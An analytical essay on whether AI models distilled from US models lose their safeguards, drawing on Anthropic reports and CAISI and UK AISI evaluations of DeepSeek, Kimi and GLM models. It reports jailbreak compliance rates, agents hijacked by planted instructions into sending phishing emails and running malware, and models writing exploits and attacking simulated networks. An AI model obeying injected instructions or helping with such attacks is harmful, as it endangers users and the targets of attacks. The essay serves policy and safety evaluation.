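Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a single paragraph on safety, it argued that models made by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards US developers build to stop people using AI for bioweapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic added that the risk multiplies if the companies release these models openly.

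In the post, Anthropic gave evidence of who ran the campaigns, how large they were and which of Claude's skills they targeted. It reported no tests of how the resulting models respond to harmful requests.

The companies mostly asked Claude for coding, tool use and reasoning. Such data contains few refusals, which gives some reason to expect that a student model trained on it would not learn Claude's refusals. But Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to shape what its models decline to discuss as well as what they can do.

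Anthropic also points out that developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, which it calls legitimate. If distillation by itself removed safeguards, those models would lack them too. The difference must come largely from the developer's other safety work.

By October, Anthropic's wording was more careful. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says companies have released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards". A model could refuse most harmful requests and still fit this description if it were so capable that its remaining failures were serious. This claim is easier to defend than the February one but harder to test, because nobody has defined how robust proportionate safeguards must be. Anthropic's example is Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, which it says distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

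In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US models on a large scale. The agencies' main complaint in the executive summary is that these companies took proprietary capabilities, saved time and money, and threatened US technological leadership. The summary doesn't address whether the resulting models refuse harmful requests. Its three recommendations are to detect distillation, alter the answers given to suspected distillers and share intelligence.

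According to Lawfare, Anthropic made similar arguments in a letter to US lawmakers about Alibaba, warning that distillation would speed up China's development of cyber capabilities, turn American investment into a subsidy for competitors and help China's military.

The claim about missing safeguards therefore comes mainly from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The claim may still be correct, but this rivalry makes independent tests more important.

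### Safety work by the accused companies

The February claim is too strong if taken literally, because several of the accused companies do safety work. DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward and runs an external filter on its own service, and Alibaba has published safety training for a small Qwen3 model.

Z.ai described its safeguards when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, before Anthropic criticised the model. According to ChinaTechNews's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it also held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing,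 believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

Z.ai's account of where GLM-5.3's skills came from also differs from Anthropic's. The model has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. Both accounts could be true, since a developer can use a rival's model to create reinforcement learning tasks.

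Announcing safeguards doesn't show that they work, of course. Despite its safety reward, R1 was still fairly unsafe without its filter.

### DeepSeek's models under a jailbreak

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested models from several of the accused companies. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, an updated R1 and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

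CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It planted malicious instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

The 86-point gap is far too large to be noise, and it fits DeepSeek's own finding that R1 is very vulnerable to jailbreaks without its filter. But jailbreaks can defeat safety training, so the result shows that refusals are fragile rather than absent. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four US models, is also available to download. Its separate score would help show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from filters outside the model, but NIST's announcement gives only the combined figure.

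The result is also weak evidence about distillation from US models. The agencies list 12 US models as sources for R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1's original release in January 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after R1-0528, so they can't have contributed to the model that did so badly.

Public testing has been incomplete. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it reported on capabilities and political censorship but not on harmful requests.

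### GLM-5.2: refusals that depend on the framing

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the most detailed government test of safeguards. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed.

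GLM-5.2 behaved very differently as an agent. In ten tasks, CAISI gave it a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a known flaw and asked it to write code that exploits the flaw. It never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused 26% of such tasks at random would still refuse none of the ten about 5% of the time. The tasks also have no openly malicious purpose, and a security team might make the same request to check how serious a flaw is. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't overtly malicious. Safety-tuned student models show a similar weakness when they have to infer a harmful aim.

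On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but much more often than the US ones. It also resisted all publicly available attempts to hijack it as an agent. If the agencies are right, all the Chinese companies in this comparison distilled US models, so distillation evidently doesn't determine how safe a model will be.

CAISI's comparison of US and Chinese models can't show whose models had better safety training, because it tested them in different configurations. A developer can put safeguards in the model itself, by training it to refuse, or in the system around it, for example with a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the US models with both kinds of safeguards, as the public gets them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filter, as someone who downloaded them might.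 The results are still a fair comparison of what a criminal could get from each model.

In its capability tests, CAISI switched off the US models' external filters but left their trained refusals in place. On all 41 V8 exploit tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The US models' training evidently didn't stop them from building exploits either. On this kind of task, US companies' protection seems to come largely from their filters, which distillation can't copy.

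### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of a model that faces a specific distillation accusation and has been tested by governments. The US agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

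One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack.

The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average in the same simulation, also with their external filters off. Kimi K3's attacks in the simulation therefore aren't good evidence that copying Claude removed a refusal Claude would have shown, though they do show a real risk once anyone can download the model. Testing Kimi K3 and Claude without filters, on requests with an openly criminal purpose, would be more informative.

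In September, Anthropic published its own test of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". They report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards.

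These rates support Anthropic's October complaint, because GLM-5.3 is both highly capable and easy to misuse. They don't show that it had no safety training, since the attacks had safeguards to bypass. The rates look much worse than CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, but the requests and attacks differed, so it is unclear whether Z.ai's refusals weakened between versions.

A better test of whether distillation is to blame would compare two versions of one company's model, trained with and without the copied data and given the same safety tuning. Without that comparison, the results are explained equally well by the simpler possibility that the company spent less on safeguards than its US rivals. It might have released an equally unsafe model even if it had developed the same skills independently.

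*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions. The answer depends partly on timing. UK AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, while open models from early to mid-2025 trailed by six to ten months. If distillation saves a company a few months, it brings the danger forward by about that much and gives defenders less time to prepare.

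### What a downloaded model leaves behind

In CAISI's GLM-5.2 comparison, every model that lacked external filters was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. A developer's filter runs on the developer's servers and doesn't come with the download. Of the three protections Z.ai described for GLM-5.3, only the training to reject malicious tasks is part of the weights.

Newsroom America (2026) reports that nobody can revoke access to a downloaded model, whereas Anthropic screens requests to Claude and can close the accounts of people who misuse it. Later fine-tuning can also remove an open model's refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

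This problem comes from releasing a model's weights, whether or not the model is distilled. A distilled model that stays on its developer's servers can have a good filter.

### Who should supply the filter

If filters provide much of the protection, there is a good case for making a model's deployer, instead of its developer, responsible for safety. A deployer knows its users, and a security firm may need help with exploits that a homework service should block. Trained refusals are the same for both, so making them stricter for the homework service means the model refuses more of the security firm's legitimate requests. A deployer can also update a filter when a new jailbreak appears, without retraining the model. DeepSeek's filter stopped nearly all jailbreaks of R1.

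The argument fails for the people Anthropic is most worried about, because a criminal who downloads a model is also its deployer and has no reason to install a filter. Safety tuning wouldn't stop a determined criminal either, since they can undo it. The developer's most important decision against such users is whether to release the weights.

Safety tuning matters more when users won't retrain the model. Many small companies will run a downloaded model as is, and many people who might misuse one won't know how to retrain it. In both cases, the refusals trained into the model may be the only protection, so developers have a reason to include them even though others can remove them.

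Developers of the most capable cyber models differ in how much they restrict access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using theirs, while Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights to everyone.

Supporters of open release argue that it has benefits a registration system would lose. According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said the clearest benefit is preventing a few companies from concentrating power. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's skills can help defenders too.

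So far there is little public evidence of serious harm. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and attacks with a privately run model are hard to trace because its developer has no record of what users asked.
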